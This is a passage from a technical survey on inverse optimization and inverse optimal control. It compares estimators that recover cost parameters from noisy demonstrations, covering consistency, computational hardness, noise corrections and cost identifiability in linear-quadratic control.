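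By Theorem 2, minimising the smoothed loss for any fixed ε above zero gives the lowest possible smoothed risk in the limit. Under this risk, a prediction counts as good if some ε-optimal decision is close to the record. This guarantee is weaker than ordinary risk consistency, but for a given set of records, the smoothed estimates approach minimisers of the original loss as ε shrinks to zero.

A fixed ε can reintroduce a bias. In the thermostat set-up, the ε-optimal decisions form an interval around u/θ, extending √(2ε/θ) on each side. A flatter cost widens this interval and brings it closer to the records, which lowers the estimate. If the signal and the noise are normally distributed and ε is 0.001, the estimate converges to about 0.99. Aswani and colleagues avoid this bias by setting ε to zero whenever the cost is strictly convex.

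### The cost of computing the estimate

The estimator is a bilevel problem, because the search for θ has the demonstrator's own optimisation problem as a constraint. Aswani and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that it is also NP-hard, by turning a problem already known to be NP-hard, best rank-1 tensor approximation, into an inverse problem. The task in best rank-1 approximation is to find three lists of numbers, a, b and c, whose products aᵢbⱼcₖ are as close as possible, in total squared error, to the entries of a given three-dimensional table of numbers (a tensor of order 3).

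In the corresponding inverse problem, each input is a cell (i, j, k) of the table, and the recorded decision is the number in that cell. The agent chooses x to minimise (x − aᵢbⱼcₖ)², so its optimal decision is aᵢbⱼcₖ. The parameters that best predict the records therefore give the best rank-1 approximation of the table, and a fast method for all inverse problems would also solve every such approximation problem quickly.

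The agent's own problem in this construction is trivial. All the difficulty comes from multiplying unknown parameters together, so the theorem is about the worst case. Some inverse problems are very easy. In the earlier example with cost ½x² − (θ + u)x and no constraints, the estimate is the average of y − u.

To solve the harder cases, the analyst has to write "x is optimal under θ" as something a computer can handle. The KKT conditions are one possibility, but complementary slackness leaves two cases for each limit in each record, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Aswani and colleagues use duality instead. Suppose the thermostat cost, ½θx² − ux, comes with the limit x ≤ 1. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the dual function h(λ) is the lowest value, over all x, of the cost plus λ(x − 1). It never exceeds the minimum feasible cost, and the cost f(x) of a feasible decision never falls below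 it. Requiring f(x) ≤ h(λ) therefore forces both to equal the minimum. The gap between them works out as

f(x) − h(λ) = (θ/2)(x − (u − λ)/θ)² + λ(1 − x).

Neither term can be negative, so a gap of zero means that both are zero. Setting the first term to zero gives the stationarity condition, and setting the second to zero gives complementary slackness. Combining these conditions into a single inequality makes the problem convex in x and λ when θ is fixed, because the cost is convex in x and the dual function is concave in λ. The smoothed version allows a gap of at most ε instead of zero. The method requires a formula for the dual function, which exists for linear, quadratic and many other common problems.

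The problem is still not convex in θ, so the enumeration algorithm lays a grid over the candidate parameters, solves the convex problem at each grid point and keeps the θ with the lowest loss. For a given set of records, a sufficiently fine grid and a sufficiently small ε bring the result as close as desired to an exact minimiser (Theorem 5). The theorem gives no rule for how fine the grid must be, and Aswani and colleagues suggest choosing the grid spacing and ε by cross-validation, which tests each choice on data held back from the fit. If the grid stays fixed while the data grow, its spacing limits the accuracy unless the true θ is a grid point.

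The computation needed for enumeration grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A grid from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has 201 points for one parameter, 40,401 for two and more than 300 billion for five. Aswani and colleagues recommend the algorithm for at most four or five parameters, and even that many would require a much coarser grid. For larger problems they offer a polynomial-time method that denoises the records first.

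### Imposing optimality on the fitted trajectory

Researchers who study human movement often want to estimate several weights from trajectories with hundreds of time steps, which makes a grid infeasible. Traditionally, they try one set of weights after another and solve the forward problem for each. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, replace the forward problem with its KKT conditions and solve jointly for the weights θ, a fitted trajectory zᵢ for each demonstration, and the multipliers νᵢ. They minimise the squared distance between the fitted and recorded trajectories, subject to the fitted trajectories satisfying the KKT conditions exactly.

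The inverse KKT methods use the same conditions but insert the recorded trajectory into them. In the thermostat set-up, where the only condition is a zero gradient, the difference looks like this:

| Method | Quantity to minimise | Constraint | Limit of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation-minimising | (θy − u)² | none | 0.8 |
| Single-level prediction-fitting | (y − x)² | θx − u = 0 | 1 |

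The unknown θ multiplies the noisy record y in the first row and the fitted decision x in the second. For a fixed θ, the constraint makes x equal to u/θ, so x contains no noise. Substituting this expression for x gives the prediction error, so the second method is the estimator of Aswani and colleagues in another form.

The advantage is computational. The solver uses derivatives of the KKT conditions to determine how the fitted trajectory must change when the weights change, whereas the traditional search in this field uses no derivatives. The method solves the forward problem only once, at an initial guess of the weights, to obtain a starting point. But the number of unknowns grows with every demonstration. Bečanović and colleagues simulate a two-joint arm over 120 time steps, so each demonstration adds roughly 700 positions, velocities and accelerations, plus the multipliers.

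Bečanović and colleagues exclude inequality constraints, which would bring back complementary slackness. They argue that people rarely move at their physical limits in ordinary tasks, and that the recorded data are often far from any limit a model would reasonably include. This argument is plausible for reaching towards a cup, but less so for a sprint or a maximal jump.

Non-convex problems are a more serious difficulty. The KKT conditions are then necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so a trajectory that satisfies them may be a saddle point or a maximum. Suppose a demonstrator minimises ¼x⁴ − ½θx², where θ is between 1 and 2. The best decisions are √θ and −√θ, which are both at least 1 in absolute value. The gradient, x³ − θx, is also zero at x = 0, which is a local maximum of the cost. If the noisy record is 0.4, it is 0.6 from the nearest possible optimum, x = 1, but only 0.4 from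 x = 0. The single-level method would pick x = 0, where any θ fits equally well.

Bečanović and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no such failures in their simulations. They expect real movement data to lie close to minimisers and so steer the search towards them. For convex problems with linear equality constraints, the KKT conditions are sufficient, and the consistency theorems apply provided the solver finds the global minimum. The arm problem is not in this class because the constraint on the hand's final position is nonlinear in the joint angles.

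### Demonstrators who are only approximately optimal

The estimators so far assume that the demonstrator's decisions were optimal before noise affected the record. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization* (Aswani, 2017) relaxes this assumption by letting the demonstrator choose any feasible decision whose cost is within ε₀ of the minimum. Such an occupant would accept any setting in the interval u/θ ± √(2ε₀/θ). Measurement noise then adds an error from a known, bounded range. The analyst wants to estimate both θ₀ and the tolerance ε₀, which measures how predictable the demonstrator is.

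Each candidate pair (ε, θ) determines the set of records that a demonstrator with tolerance ε and objective θ could produce, including noise. The estimator chooses the pair that minimises the sum of squared distances from the actual records to this set, plus ε as a penalty. Without the penalty, it could fit any data perfectly by choosing a large enough ε. At the true pair (ε₀, θ₀), every distance is zero and the total is ε₀. Any pair with a larger tolerance has a higher total because of the penalty. If a pair's set excludes some records that the true demonstrator could produce, its summed distance grows without limit as more data are collected. Aswani proves that the estimate converges to (ε₀, θ₀) with probability 1, which is stronger than convergence in probability.

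The proof assumes that demonstrators use their whole tolerance, so that every part of the set of acceptable decisions has some chance of appearing. It also assumes identifiability, meaning that no other pair of θ and ε with a tolerance of ε₀ or less covers all possible records. This can fail when the inputs vary too little, because a flatter cost makes a wider range of decisions acceptable at the same tolerance. Suppose the true values in the thermostat set-up are θ₀ = 1 and ε₀ = 1. If the signal u is always 0.5 or −0.5, the pair θ ≈ 0.55, ε ≈ 0.91 covers every possible record with a smaller tolerance, and the estimator converges to that pair. If the signal is always 1 or −1, the estimator converges to the true values.

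Another restriction is that the analyst must know the bounds of the noise, and normally distributed noise has none. For that case, Aswani suggests a heuristic in which the assumed range grows slowly with n, and a maximum likelihood estimator for noise of known density, but he proves consistency for neither. It is hard to do without some knowledge of the noise, because widely scattered records could come from a careless demonstrator or a poor sensor. To compute the estimate, he proposes either the same grid search with the tolerance as an extra dimension, or a smoothed dual function that a standard nonlinear solver can use because its derivatives always exist.

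Aswani also shows that the older KKT and variational-inequality methods are inconsistent when used to estimate the tolerance. In his example, a demonstrator with the cost x² chooses uniformly between −1 and 1. Every feasible decision costs between 0 and 1, so the true tolerance is 1. The noise is uniform between −r and r. He proves that both methods' estimates exceed r/3 in the limit, so they grow without bound as the noise increases. In the proof he gives the records a triangular distribution, which is correct only when r = 1, but a direct calculation confirms the conclusion. When r is 3, the KKT estimate converges to about 3.1 and the variational-inequality estimate to about 9.8.

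The example contains no unknown θ, so the result concerns only the tolerance, which neither method was designed to estimate. Each method produces an average violation, which can differ from a maximum tolerance even without noise. With exact records, the variational-inequality figure in this example would be about 1.67.

### Newer estimators and rates of convergence

For linear objectives, Li and colleagues propose a loss that avoids the bilevel search. The optimal decision is usually at a corner of the feasible set and jumps to another corner as θ changes, so the derivative of the prediction error is either zero or undefined. Their method adds a small curved term, such as λ‖x‖² with λ known, to the demonstrator's cost so that the decision moves smoothly with θ. The loss measures how suboptimal the recorded decision is in this smoothed problem, and it is convex if the objective is also linear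 in θ.

Minimising suboptimality gave biased estimates in the thermostat set-up because the unknown θ multiplied x², and therefore the square of the noise. In the new loss, the coefficient of the squared term is known, so the noise adds the same expected amount under every candidate, provided its mean is zero for each input. The smoothing still assumes a curvature that the demonstrator's real objective lacks, but Li and colleagues prove that the smoothed decisions approach the original ones as λ shrinks.

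*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses Bayesian inference to produce a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single estimate. The corresponding guarantee is posterior consistency, which means that the distribution concentrates on the true parameter as data accumulate. According to the paper, an earlier framework based on Bayesian optimisation didn't establish posterior consistency.

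Aswani and colleagues left open the convergence rates of their algorithms. Later results mostly concern decisions or losses. For data without noise, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, prove that the error of the predicted decisions in new situations is at most of order d/T, where d is the number of unknown parameters and T the number of demonstrations. They also show that this rate is the best possible for the estimators they consider. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) cites a bound of order √(d/N) on the expected suboptimality under learned weights, where N is the number of records, but this bound doesn't show that the weights themselves are close to the true ones.

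*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) gives an explicit error bound for the special case where the analyst observes the same decision K times with noise, such as when a patient with a stable diet records meals for months. The estimator fits a single optimal decision to all the records. If σ² is the expected squared size of the noise, the average distance between the fitted and true decisions is at most 2σ/√K. With 100 records, the average error is at most 0.2σ.

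Fitting predicted behaviour doesn't make the objective any clearer. With a linear cost, the optimal decision is almost always a corner of the feasible set, and that corner stays optimal after a small change in the cost vector. A cone of cost vectors is therefore compatible with the decision, and more records of the same decision cannot narrow it. Ahmadi and colleagues report the entire cone instead of choosing one vector from it. If the fitted decision is then rounded to a corner, their method recovers the true corner and its cone with probability tending to 1.

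## Repairing the optimality-condition method

Methods that minimise violations of the optimality conditions avoid the difficult search that prediction fitting requires. If the model is correct, they go wrong only because they plug noisy decisions into those conditions. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the conditions and deal with the noise separately, by averaging it out beforehand, correcting the regression for it, or modelling its distribution.

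### Denoising the decisions first

If the occupant in the thermostat set-up faces each value of the signal ten times and the analyst averages the ten records, the noise variance falls from 0.25 to 0.025, and the squared-gradient estimate converges to 1/1.025 ≈ 0.976 instead of 0.8. With a hundred repeats, the limit is 0.998. Any fixed number of repeats leaves some bias, so consistency requires the number of repeats to grow.

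Averaging also helps at a limit. In the counterexample of Aswani and colleagues, the records that caused the problem were 9 and 11, on either side of a limit of 10. Their average is 10, so the slackness residual is zero.

Exact repeats are rare when the input varies continuously. The semiparametric algorithm of Aswani and colleagues instead averages the decisions that the agent made under similar inputs. The smoothed decision for record i is

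x̄ᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼyⱼ / (nγᵐτ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ).

The weight Kᵢⱼ depends on the distance between the inputs uᵢ and uⱼ, and is zero when this distance exceeds the bandwidth γ. The number of input variables is m. The small constant τ keeps the denominator away from zero where records are sparse, but it also pulls the smoothed decisions towards zero. If the density of the input is 0.5 and τ is 0.05, the decisions shrink by about 9%.

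A narrower bandwidth reduces bias but averages fewer records. Suppose the optimal decision is the smaller of u and 1. At u = 1 it is 1, but an equally weighted average of decisions at evenly spread inputs from 0.8 to 1.2 converges to 0.95, because the optimal decision is below 1 for half of those inputs. Both γ and τ therefore have to shrink as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the number of records in each window keeps growing.

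The second step treats the smoothed decisions as exact and chooses the θ that minimises their average suboptimality. Minimising suboptimality on the raw thermostat records led to a biased estimate of 0.894, but the noise that caused this bias disappears in the limit when the records are smoothed first.

This step still takes little computation. For each record, the algorithm minimises the gap between the cost of x̄ᵢ and the dual function. If the cost is linear in θ, apart from a known term, and the constraints don't depend on θ, the dual function is a minimum of functions linear in θ and the multipliers, so it is concave and the whole problem is convex. If smoothing puts a decision outside the feasible set, the analyst can move it to the nearest feasible point without losing consistency.

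### Theorem 7 and the slow rate

Theorem 7 of Aswani and colleagues shows that the estimate of the semiparametric algorithm approaches the minimiser of the squared prediction error, and therefore the true parameter. The theorem keeps the assumptions of their consistency theorem for prediction fitting and adds several more:

- The analyst knows the constraints, and the cost is linear in the unknown parameters apart from a known term.
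- The cost is strictly convex and twice continuously differentiable.
- Large errors are exponentially rare, as they are for normal noise.
- The inputs come from a bounded region, and their density is smooth and nowhere close to zero, so that every window eventually contains many records.

The normally distributed signal used for some of the thermostat calculations would violate the last condition, while a uniformly distributed one would satisfy it. The proof requires the cost to rise at least quadratically around its minimum. Strict convexity doesn't always ensure this, although Aswani and colleagues say it does when some point lies strictly inside the constraints. For example, the function x⁴ is strictly convex but flatter at its minimum than any parabola.

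Their Proposition 9 shows that, with probability approaching 1 as the number of records n grows, the largest error among the smoothed decisions is at most n^(−1/(18m)), where m is the number of input variables. With one input variable and a million records, the bound is 0.46. Halving the bound takes 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many records with one input variable, and about 69 billion times as many with two. The true error may shrink much faster than this upper bound.

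Some slowness is unavoidable, however, because similar inputs become rare as the number of input variables grows. If the inputs are evenly spread, a window that covers a fifth of each variable's range contains a fifth of the records when there is one variable, 4% when there are two, and about one in ten million when there are ten. With that many variables, a narrow window is almost empty, and a wide one averages decisions that the agent made in very different situations.

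The number of unknown parameters doesn't appear in this bound, and computing time grows polynomially with that number, rather than exponentially as in the grid search. The algorithm therefore suits problems with many parameters and few inputs, such as a detailed comfort model in which only the outside temperature varies.

### Correcting for errors in variables

Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024), in *Inverse optimal control as an errors-in-variables problem*, keep the KKT conditions but treat them as a regression with noisy explanatory variables. For a sequence of actions U, the stationarity condition has the form

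J(U)β = 0.

The vector β contains the unknown weights and multipliers, and the matrix J(U) contains the gradients of the cost features and the constraints. Estimating β is a linear regression in which the dependent variable is always zero. The analyst must calculate the regressors, J(U), from the recorded actions, so any noise in the actions enters the regressors.

A system with a single action shows what happens. The state starts at 2, the action a changes it to 2 + a, and the demonstrator minimises θ(2 + a)² + a². Half the gradient is θ(2 + a) + a. If the true θ is 1, the optimal action is −1. The analyst records −1 + w and obtains

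θ(1 + w) + (−1 + w) = (θ − 1) + (θ + 1)w.

The noise appears twice, through the action and through the state that the analyst calculates from that action. If the noise has variance 0.25, the expected square is (θ − 1)² + 0.25(θ + 1)², which is smallest at θ = 0.6.

The textbook correction subtracts the contribution of the noise. In this example, it removes 0.25(θ + 1)² from the average square, and the minimum moves to 1. In the thermostat set-up, it removes 0.25θ², so the estimate converges to 1/(1.25 − 0.25) = 1. The correction is only as good as the assumed variance:

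| Assumed noise variance (true value 0.25) | Limit of the estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 4 |

If the assumed variance is 1.25 or more, the corrected loss has no minimum. Even with the right variance, the corrected estimator is somewhat less precise than the prediction-fitting estimator. For normally distributed signal and noise, its standard error is about 0.61/√n, compared with 0.5/√n.

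Rickenbach and colleagues estimate the noise-free actions together with the weights, instead of subtracting a variance. They use several demonstrations that all follow the same optimal sequence apart from noise. If the noise is normally distributed, they combine its likelihood with priors on the unknowns and search for the most probable values. They use random sampling to estimate the noise covariance and get a starting point for the search. If the noise distribution is unknown, they use total least squares. Among the sequences that satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, this method finds the one closest to all the recorded sequences. It alternates between fitting that sequence and estimating the noise covariance from the remaining errors.

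The total least squares version is a prediction-fitting estimator. It has the same form as the single-level method of Bečanović and colleagues, with added inequality constraints and a weighting for the noise. It is consistent for the same reason, but it loses convexity, the main computational advantage of violation minimisation. The problem is convex in the weights for fixed actions and in the actions for fixed weights, but not in both together.

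Rickenbach and colleagues state that both versions are consistent for linear systems with zero-mean additive noise, polytopic constraints (limits with flat faces, such as a maximum speed) and quadratic features, if the solver finds the global minimum. The proof shows that the true actions and weights minimise the loss in the limit, but it doesn't rule out other minimisers. For example, setting all weights and multipliers to zero satisfies J(U)β = 0 for every U and gives the same limiting loss. The guarantee therefore also needs a normalisation and an identifiability condition, neither of which appears in the theorems.

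The assumption of a single optimal sequence matters too, because repeats can't separate objectives that agree on it.

They tested the methods on three simulated systems, with noise of 5%, 10% and 20% of the average input, and repeated each experiment ten times. The comparison method minimises the squared stationarity residual without a correction. The entries are average root-mean-square errors in the weights:

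| System | Method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | Uncorrected | 2.38 | 1.41 | 2.89 |
| | Corrected | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| Steered vehicle | Uncorrected | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| | Corrected | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Insulin and glucose | Uncorrected | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Corrected | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The correction helps in every case, but in the vehicle results, something other than noisy regressors probably caused most of the uncorrected error. That error hardly changes as the noise quadruples, whereas bias from noisy regressors should grow with the noise.

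The theorems cover only the spring and damper, because the other two systems are nonlinear. In the glucose model, insulin doses can't be negative, so where the optimal dose is zero, errors can only be upward and their mean isn't zero. Rickenbach and colleagues also had to tune the solver separately for each experiment, and they call this tuning delicate. They don't report how the error changes with the number of demonstrations, so the experiments support the correction in small samples but don't test its consistency.

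### Adding a likelihood for the noise

Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, compare three methods based on the KKT conditions:

- Method 1, the benchmark, minimises the squared gradient at the recorded actions. It allows a multiplier only for a constraint that the record touches or exceeds.
- Method 2 chooses the weights whose optimal actions make the recorded ones most probable, assuming normal errors with a known covariance.
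- Method 3 also allows for error in the recorded initial state and estimates the true one.

The logarithm of a normal density is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so Method 2 is also a prediction-fitting estimator. The difficulty is again the number of possible combinations of active constraints. A constraint is active when the optimal decision lies on its limit. If each of ten actions can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between the two, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

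Menner and Zeilinger reduce this number with a branch-and-bound search, which discards combinations that can't beat a solution it has already found. Take the thermostat set-up with the limit x ≤ 1 and a true θ of 1. For signals of 0.5 and 2, the optimal decisions are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the records are 0.6 and 0.9. With equal noise variances, the most likely θ is the one with the smallest total squared error, and the search proceeds as follows:

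1. Fit θ on the assumption that neither decision is constrained. The best total squared error is about 0.132, at θ ≈ 2.02.
2. For each record, find the smallest error that is possible if the decision was at the limit, whatever the objective. It is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for the first record and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for the second. Since 0.16 is worse than 0.132, the first decision can't have been at the limit in the best solution.
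3. Fit θ with only the second decision at the limit. The first record then gives 0.5/θ = 0.6, so θ ≈ 0.83, and the total error is 0.01. No remaining combination can do better, so the search stops.

The search solved two of the four combinations. Discarding combinations is safe because requiring a decision to be optimal as well cannot improve the fit. On the same records, Method 1 finds no active constraint because both are below 1, and its estimate is about 1.79.

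For linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints, Menner and Zeilinger show that the true weights maximise the expected log-likelihood of Method 3, that Method 2 has this property only if the recorded initial state is exact, and that Method 1 generally lacks it. Because of these restrictions, the theorems don't cover the branch-and-bound search. They also don't prove consistency, which would also need something like the uniform law of large numbers. Another weakness is that the proof for Method 3 holds the initial state at its true value, whereas the method has to estimate it.

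Method 2 is still plausibly consistent when the recorded initial state is exact. Aswani and colleagues remark that results like theirs can be proved for other losses, including a likelihood, but they don't give the proofs. However, Menner and Zeilinger's gradient method can stop at a local optimum.

Their simulations use one linear and one nonlinear system, with inputs between −1 and 1 and 1,000 trials at each combination of noise levels. The error is the relative distance between the optimal inputs under the estimated and true weights, so it measures prediction rather than recovery of the weights. This error rises fastest with noise for Method 1. Method 3 does better than Method 2 even when the initial state is nearly exact. For the linear system, the median computing times are 0.15 seconds for Method 1, 1.19 for Method 2 and 3.07 for Method 3. Each trial contains a single demonstration,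 so these results don't show whether the error would vanish with more data.

### When noise hides the active constraints

In the two-record example, Method 1 failed because noise moved a decision off its limit. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) addresses this problem. If the noise is continuous, a record lies exactly on a limit with probability zero, so complementary slackness forces every multiplier to zero and the method estimates the objective as if there were no constraints.

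Truncating the data, by moving any record beyond a limit back onto it, restores some of the active constraints. It does not correct records that noise has moved inside the limit, which happens about half the time if the noise is symmetric.

The relaxation first replaces each constraint with a penalty in the cost. In the thermostat set-up, the limit x ≤ 1 becomes an extra cost ρ·max(0, x − 1). For θ = 1 and u = 2, the true multiplier is 1, so any ρ of at least 1 keeps the optimal decision at 1, while ρ = 0.5 lets it rise to 1.5. Such a penalty is called exact because a large enough finite ρ reproduces the constrained solution. The analyst estimates ρ, which replaces the multiplier, along with the weights.

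The penalty's slope still jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. The next step replaces the penalty with its expected value under normal noise, whose slope rises gradually. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is 0.16 when the records average 0.9, 0.5 when they average 1 and 0.84 when they average 1.1. A constraint can therefore influence the estimate even if many records lie inside it. The exact slope matters little, because ρ can compensate.

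The smoothed penalty is never exactly zero, so every constraint at every time step would have its own free ρ, and the data would not determine the weights. Rickenbach and colleagues therefore ignore any penalty of 0.005 or less. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this keeps constraints whose records average more than about 0.87. But the smoothed penalty at the limit is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is below about 0.0125, the same cutoff would ignore an active constraint. For their almost noiseless experiments, they lower the cutoff to zero.

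The only theorem about estimation covers exact demonstrations, for which the penalty method and the ordinary KKT method give the same weights. Rickenbach and colleagues offer no guarantee for noisy data and acknowledge that least-squares estimates of this kind are generally biased. The evidence for the relaxation is therefore experimental. With ten demonstrations per experiment and 5% noise, the average errors in the weights were:

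| System | KKT method | KKT method with truncation | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, spring and damper | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Inverted pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Steered vehicle | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

Truncation is slightly better on the simplest system, but the relaxation is far better on the other two. When the vehicle model's assumed length was off by up to 5%, the relaxation's error rose only to 0.61.

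However, the relaxed method also averages the gradient over the ten demonstrations before squaring it, whereas the other two methods square it separately for each demonstration. In the thermostat set-up, averaging first would by itself move the limit from 0.8 to 0.976. An experiment that averaged the gradient first in all three methods would show how much of the improvement comes from the relaxation.

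### What the analyst has to know in advance

All of these methods require the features of the cost and the constraints, and for a controlled system also the dynamics. Their other requirements differ:

| Repair | About the noise | About the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel denoising | Mean zero, with extreme errors rare | Many records at similar inputs |
| Subtracting the noise variance | Its variance | No repeats needed if the variance is known |
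| Joint estimation of actions and weights | Mean zero; the covariance comes from the data | Repeats of one optimal sequence |
| KKT conditions with a likelihood | Normal, with known covariance | Initial state exact, or with an error of known covariance |
| Constraint relaxation | Normal, with known covariance | Repeats of one optimal sequence |

An analyst who doesn't know the noise variance can estimate it from repeated records of the same decision. Half the average squared difference between two such records converges to the variance, whatever the objective. Without repeated records or a separate test of the sensor, the variance in the table is an assumption, and any error in it passes directly into the estimate.

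Fitting predictions requires neither repeats nor a noise variance, so a repair is mainly worthwhile if it keeps the computational advantage of the optimality conditions. Kernel denoising keeps it because its second step is convex, and subtracting the noise variance keeps it if that variance isn't too large. Joint estimation and the likelihood methods bring back a non-convex search, although the KKT conditions can make that search faster.

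## Linear-quadratic control

Many of the methods that require exactly optimal behaviour involve solving a non-convex optimisation problem. Linear systems with quadratic costs have enough structure to allow a consistent estimator that can be computed by convex optimisation, even when noise affects both the system and the recorded demonstrations.

### The regulator and the Riccati recursion

In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, the state x of a system changes according to

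xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ.

The state has n components, such as positions and velocities. The letter u now stands for the demonstrator's control, as is usual in this field, and has m components. The process noise w has mean zero. The demonstrator minimises the expected sum over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu,

where Q penalises departures of the state from zero and R penalises effort.

The lowest expected cost from time t onwards has the form xᵀPₜx plus a constant. At the final time, P equals Q, or zero if the final state carries no cost. The Riccati recursion then works backwards:

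Pₜ = Q + AᵀPₜ₊₁A − AᵀPₜ₊₁B(R + BᵀPₜ₊₁B)⁻¹BᵀPₜ₊₁A.

The first term is the cost of the current state, the second is the later cost if the demonstrator does nothing now, and the third is what the best control saves. That control is

uₜ = −Kₜxₜ, with the gain Kₜ = (R + BᵀPₜ₊₁B)⁻¹BᵀPₜ₊₁A.

Process noise raises the expected cost but doesn't change the gain.

With one state, one control and A = B = Q = R = 1, the recursion gives:

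| Controls left | P for the next state | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 1.615 | 0.618 |

The demonstrator reacts less strongly near the end, when a large state has less time to add to the cost. Far from the end, the gain hardly changes from one step to the next.

In linear-quadratic control, the optimal behaviour is a list of gain matrices, and algebraic equations relate them to the cost matrix Q. An analyst can therefore work out exactly which costs produce a given set of gains, and can express the search for Q as matrix equations and inequalities. In most other control problems, an analyst can only compute optimal behaviour numerically, one objective at a time.

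### A scalar example with noisy records

Over an infinite horizon, P is the same at every step. Keep A = B = R = 1, and write q, p and k for Q, P and the gain. The recursion becomes p = q + p/(1 + p), and the gain is k = p/(1 + p). Therefore p = k/(1 − k), and

q = p − k = k²/(1 − k).

If q = 1, then k² + k − 1 = 0, so k ≈ 0.618. Apart from process noise, the state shrinks to 1 − k ≈ 0.382 of its previous value at each step.

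With exact records, the analyst can regress the next state on the current one. The coefficient converges to 0.382 despite the process noise, because the noise is independent of the current state. The formula then gives the correct q.

Now suppose that the records are y = x + v, where the measurement noise v makes up 20% of the variance of y. As in the thermostat example, noise in the explanatory variable shrinks the regression coefficient, here by the same 20%. The resulting bias in q depends on which regression the analyst runs:

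| Regression | Coefficient in the limit | Implied k | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next recorded state on the current one | 0.8 × 0.382 ≈ 0.306 | 0.694 | 1.58 |
| Exactly recorded control on the recorded state | −0.8 × 0.618 ≈ −0.494 | 0.494 | 0.48 |

In the first regression, the noise makes the state appear to return to zero faster than it actually does, so the demonstrator seems to care more about keeping the state near zero. In the second, the control appears to respond less to the state than it actually does.

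The previous record can remove the bias if the measurement noise is white, meaning that errors at different times are uncorrelated. It then serves as an instrument, a variable that is correlated with the true current state but not with the error in its record. The estimate is the ratio

E[yₜ₊₁yₜ₋₁] / E[yₜyₜ₋₁] = (1 − k)²Var(x) / ((1 − k)Var(x)) = 1 − k.

The measurement noise drops out because no product contains the same error twice, so the analyst doesn't need to know its variance. This requires the noise to be white. If half of each error carried over to the next reading, the ratio would converge to about 0.411 and the estimate of q to about 0.84. Using the instrument also makes the estimate less precise, because successive records have a correlation of only 0.31.

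Even a good estimate of the gain k can leave the cost q uncertain. Near k = 0.618, an error of 0.01 in k changes q by about 0.06. The problem is worse for larger costs, where very different values of q lead to similar behaviour. For example, q = 10 gives a gain of 0.916 and q = 100 gives 0.990.

### When trajectories determine the cost

The formula q = k²/(1 − k) gives one cost for each gain. With n state variables, Q has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, which may be more than the gain can determine. A finite horizon helps because the gain then changes over time, and the gain at each step provides further equations.

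Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that the full sequence of closed-loop matrices A − BKₜ determines Q. They fix R to the identity, put no cost on the final state and require at least n + 2 time points. They also assume that the control can steer the state anywhere, that A is invertible, and that different controls have different effects on the state.

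The proof supposes that two costs produce the same gains. Let ΔQ and ΔPₜ be the differences between their matrices.

1. The gain formula implies BᵀPₜ₊₁(A − BKₜ) = Kₜ. Since A − BKₜ is invertible, equal gains mean that BᵀΔPₜ = 0 at every step.
2. Subtracting one Riccati recursion from the other leaves ΔPₜ = ΔQ + AᵀΔPₜ₊₁A.
3. One step before the end, ΔP is ΔQ, so BᵀΔQ = 0. Two steps before the end, it is ΔQ + AᵀΔQA, so BᵀAᵀΔQ = 0 as well. Each earlier step adds another power of Aᵀ.
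4. Because the control can steer the state anywhere, only ΔQ = 0 satisfies all these equations.

With a single state, three time points are enough to identify q, but two are not. With only two, the one control affects a state that carries no cost, so the demonstrator does nothing regardless of q.

Exact trajectories must also include sufficiently varied states. Zhang and colleagues show that n trajectories are enough if their second-to-last states are linearly independent. Since the closed-loop matrices are invertible, this is equivalent to the n starting states being linearly independent.

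Fewer trajectories sometimes suffice because Q must be positive semidefinite (xᵀQx is never negative). In an example with three states and one trajectory, the equations alone allow a line of matrices, but only the true Q on that line is positive semidefinite. If the true Q is strictly positive definite, this constraint cannot single it out, because a small step along the line gives another valid cost.

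### Many costs with the same gain

Identifiability usually fails when the horizon is infinite. Zhang and Ringh study a demonstrator who minimises the average cost per step over an infinite horizon and uses a constant gain. In one of their examples, which resembles a cart, the control u changes the velocity s, and the position z moves by the current velocity at each step, so zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + sₜ. The cost is z² + u², and the optimal control is about −1.25s − 0.48z.

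Adding α(s² + 2sz) to the cost, where α is between 0 and 1, adds α times the change in the squared position, α(zₜ₊₁² − zₜ²). Over many steps these changes cancel, except for the first and last squared positions, whose contribution to the average cost vanishes as the horizon grows. The optimal control is therefore the same for every α, including α = 1, where the cost penalizes the next position instead of the current one.

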